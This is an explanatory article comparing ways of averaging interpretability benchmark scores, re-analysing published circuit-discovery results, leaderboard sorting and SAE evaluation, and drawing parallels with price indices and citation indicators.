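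CMD prevents cancellation between circuit sizes but not between prompts. It applies the absolute value only after the prompts have been averaged into f(Cₖ), a circuit's single score on a whole task, so overshoot on some prompts can still offset shortfalls on others. This is true whether the researcher averages over prompts before or after dividing.

Taking |1 − f| on each prompt before averaging would catch such errors, but a few prompts with tiny full gaps could then dominate the average. A compromise is to compute the ratio of means for each prompt group, take its distance from 1, and average those distances across groups.

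### Re-averaging the published table

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the method EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average. It is a version of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how the result would change if a connection carried its value from the altered prompt. EAP uses a single straight-line approximation, while the two EAP-IG methods average estimates from five points between the original and altered values. EAP-IG-inputs varies the model's input between those values, and EAP-IG-activations varies the activations inside the model, which takes more computation.

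Their final CMD results for these methods are below. Lower is better.

| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI | Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
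| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy | Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

There are several reasonable ways to turn each column into one number:

| Summary | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair weighted equally | 0.075 | **0.068** | 0.095 |
| Every model weighted equally | 0.070 | **0.056** | 0.067 |
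| Every task weighted equally | **0.082** | 0.083 | 0.129 |
| Pairs weighted by number of test questions | 0.062 | **0.046** | 0.078 |
| Geometric mean of the ten pairs without zeros | 0.064 | **0.052** | 0.053 |
| Pairs where the method is best or tied for best | 6 | 6 | **7** |

Each method comes first in at least one row. EAP-IG-inputs has the strongest claim to first place, because it leads in four rows and is very close to first in another. The order of the other two depends heavily on the weights. EAP is well ahead of EAP-IG-activations when every pair counts equally, but slightly behind when every model counts equally. EAP-IG-activations has two bad results on ARC with Llama, and they make up 64% of its total. Weighting the models equally reduces the influence of these results by cutting Llama's share of the weight from five elevenths to a quarter.

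The ranking also depends on how tasks are defined. The third row treats ARC Easy and ARC Challenge as separate tasks. Combining them into one task, with equal weight on each set, moves EAP-IG-inputs ahead of EAP by 0.066 to 0.070.

Weighting by questions gives the multiple-choice task almost no influence, because its test set has only 50 questions, compared with 1,000 for IOI. When every pair has equal weight, one multiple-choice question counts as much as 20 IOI prompts. The multiple-choice results are also likely to be the least precise, so equal weighting adds noise to the overall score.

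The geometric mean reverses the order of EAP and EAP-IG-activations, mainly because of IOI in Qwen, where the CMD falls from 0.15 to 0.01, a factor of 15. On the two ARC sets in Llama, the CMD rises by factors of 2.7 and 2.1, or less than 6 combined. In absolute terms, however, it rises by 0.38 on ARC and falls by only 0.14 on IOI. The geometric mean favors very small errors, as it does with unexplained shares, and it is doubtful that the improvement on IOI should outweigh both losses on ARC.

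### Rounded entries

The published entries are rounded to two decimal places. This hardly affects an ordinary average, which, like each entry, is off by at most 0.005. Rounding can't explain the 0.026 lead of EAP-IG-inputs over EAP-IG-activations in the first row, but it could explain EAP's 0.001 lead in the third row.

Rounding affects the geometric mean much more. An entry of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Changing only the IOI entry for Qwen within this range moves the geometric mean of EAP-IG-activations from 0.050 to 0.055, enough to put it on either side of EAP-IG-inputs. EAP's geometric mean is far enough behind that of EAP-IG-activations that rounding could reverse their order only if most of the errors favored EAP.

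Zeros are worse still, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. The arithmetic entry is 0.00 for both EAP-IG methods, so including it would have this effect on both means. The true value could be 0.004 or 0.0004, and using the larger instead of the smaller would raise a geometric mean of all 11 entries by 23%. The IMF suggests limiting price ratios to a range such as 0.1 to 10 before using the Jevons index, since a single extreme fall can have a large effect. A CMD published as 0.00 should instead be reported to more decimal places.

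Mueller and colleagues slightly revised the results for several pairs after their April 2025 preprint, and the revisions changed which method was ahead on the geometric mean. In the preprint, EAP-IG-activations was ahead on the geometric mean of the nine pairs without zeros, by 0.056 to 0.062. In the final results for the same nine pairs, EAP-IG-inputs is ahead by 0.063 to 0.064. EAP-IG-inputs was ahead on the ordinary average in both versions, by 0.070 to 0.089 in the preprint.

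The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Each method's score on this model measures how well it ranks the real connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking. EAP-IG-activations scores 0.81, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71. These scores can't be averaged with CMD because, unlike CMD, higher is better, and the scale is different. The best method for matching a model's output may not be the best at finding the true circuit.

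### Missing results

In 2025, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits to a BlackboxNLP workshop competition on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report each team's best methods for each pair of task and model, and mark the top two results. They give no overall average and conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method seems to depend on the measure.

An average would have been hard to interpret anyway, because no team submitted results for every pair. One team combined the importance scores from several methods. Its strongest entry, Hybrid-Ens, covered only three pairs, with CMDs of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, which average 0.03. EAP-IG-activations averages 0.095 over all 11 pairs, but it also averages 0.03 on those three.

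Price statisticians face this problem whenever a shop runs out of a product. The IMF notes that omitting the product in effect assumes that its price changed by the average of the others. Averaging only the available results similarly assumes that a method would have done as well on the missing pairs as on the rest. This is implausible for Hybrid-Ens, since its missing pairs include the ARC questions, where most methods do worst. It is safer to compare two methods only on pairs for which both have results.

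Even a matched comparison can depend on one result. Another team removed connections whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of prompts, then chose among the rest with an optimization method. Arad and colleagues describe its CMD scores as especially strong, but its average over the nine pairs it covered is 0.080, compared with 0.047 for EAP-IG-inputs. More than half of its total comes from a CMD of 0.45 on the multiple-choice task in Llama. Without that pair, the averages are 0.034 and 0.035. If that pair is kept and arithmetic, where EAP-IG-inputs has a zero, is left out, both geometric means are 0.040. The team's method is either about as good as EAP-IG-inputs or much worse, depending on how much weight a reader gives to one poor result on 50 questions.

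### What the leaderboard sorts by

The public leaderboard does use an overall score. Its code on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, sorts methods by a column called "Average". The highest average comes first for CPR and the lowest for CMD, and methods without an average go to the bottom. So a method that is excellent on a few pairs but has no average because of missing results may rank below a mediocre one.

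The leaderboard also divides the benchmark differently from the paper. Its settings on Hugging Face list addition and subtraction separately, which makes 12 pairs instead of 11. In an average with equal weights, arithmetic would then count twice and Llama would have half the total weight. The order of the three methods above would stay the same. But splitting a task changes its weight, so a leaderboard should state that weight.

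The second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular concept, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. The researcher replaces the proposed features with their values from another prompt and checks how often the output changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues summarize these results differently, reporting both the average over layers and the result for the best layer.

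Averaging over layers and taking the best layer can give opposite rankings. For the answer in Gemma's multiple-choice task, a method that learns which directions in the activations to replace averages 95% over layers, while replacing the whole activation averages 61%. In their best layers, the learned directions reach 97% and the whole activation reaches 100%. The best layer is the better summary if the aim is to find one place where replacement works, while the average is better for judging whether a method can separate the concept from other information throughout the model.

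### Refusing to give a single score

Karvonen and colleagues, who developed SAEBench, chose not to combine its measures into one number. They found that the best SAE depends on what the researcher wants to do with it, so a single score would hide the trade-offs.

The refusal is justified when the measures describe different things. Suppose SAE P scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.5 on another, while SAE Q scores 0.8 and 0.7. P has the higher weighted average if the first measure gets more than two thirds of the weight, and Q does if it gets less. The data don't determine the right weight. If P were at least as good as Q on both measures and better on one, it would rank higher with any positive weights.

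Separate scores leave the choice to readers, who may default to equal weights without thinking. Publishing the range of weights for which each SAE comes first would help. In this example, a researcher who cares equally about both measures should choose Q, and the two-thirds threshold shows how far from equal someone's priorities would have to be to justify choosing P.

### A dispute over citation averages

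A similar argument about averages among citation researchers changed how the Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University evaluates research. A paper in cell biology typically attracts more citations than one in mathematics, so evaluators compare each paper's citations with the number expected for its field and year. The centre used to divide a group's total citations by its total expected citations, a ratio of means that it called the crown indicator.

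In 2010, Tobias Opthof and Loet Leydesdorff criticized this order of calculation and argued for dividing first, paper by paper. Ludo Waltman and colleagues at the Leiden institute then compared the two indicators in *Towards a new crown indicator* (2011). They found that the mean of ratios, unlike the ratio of means, had a consistency property: if two groups have the same number of papers and each adds a paper in the same field with the same number of citations, the groups' order should not change.

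The following example breaks that rule:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| First paper: citations / expected | 20 / 10 | 3 / 1 |
| Score with one paper | 2.0 | **3.0** |
| Added paper: citations / expected | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Ratio of means with both papers | **1.50** | 1.18 |
| Mean of ratios with both papers | 1.5 | **2.0** |

Y starts ahead, and both groups then add an identical, average paper. The ratio of means now puts X ahead, because the new paper has ten times the weight of Y's first paper but the same weight as X's first paper. The mean of ratios gives each paper half the weight in both groups, so Y stays ahead. The Leiden institute moved to the mean of ratios because of these findings.

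The change introduced a problem that fidelity scores also have. A newly published paper has an expected citation count close to zero, so a single early citation can give it a very large ratio.

When researchers compare two explanations of the same model on the same prompts, the ratio of means ranks them by total recovered gap. A new prompt on which both recover the same amount cannot change their order, so the consistency argument does not apply. It applies when the full gaps differ, as they do between models or between methods with results on different tasks. Adding an identical result to both sides can then reverse a ranking by the ratio of means, but not one by the mean of ratios, as long as both sides have the same number of items.
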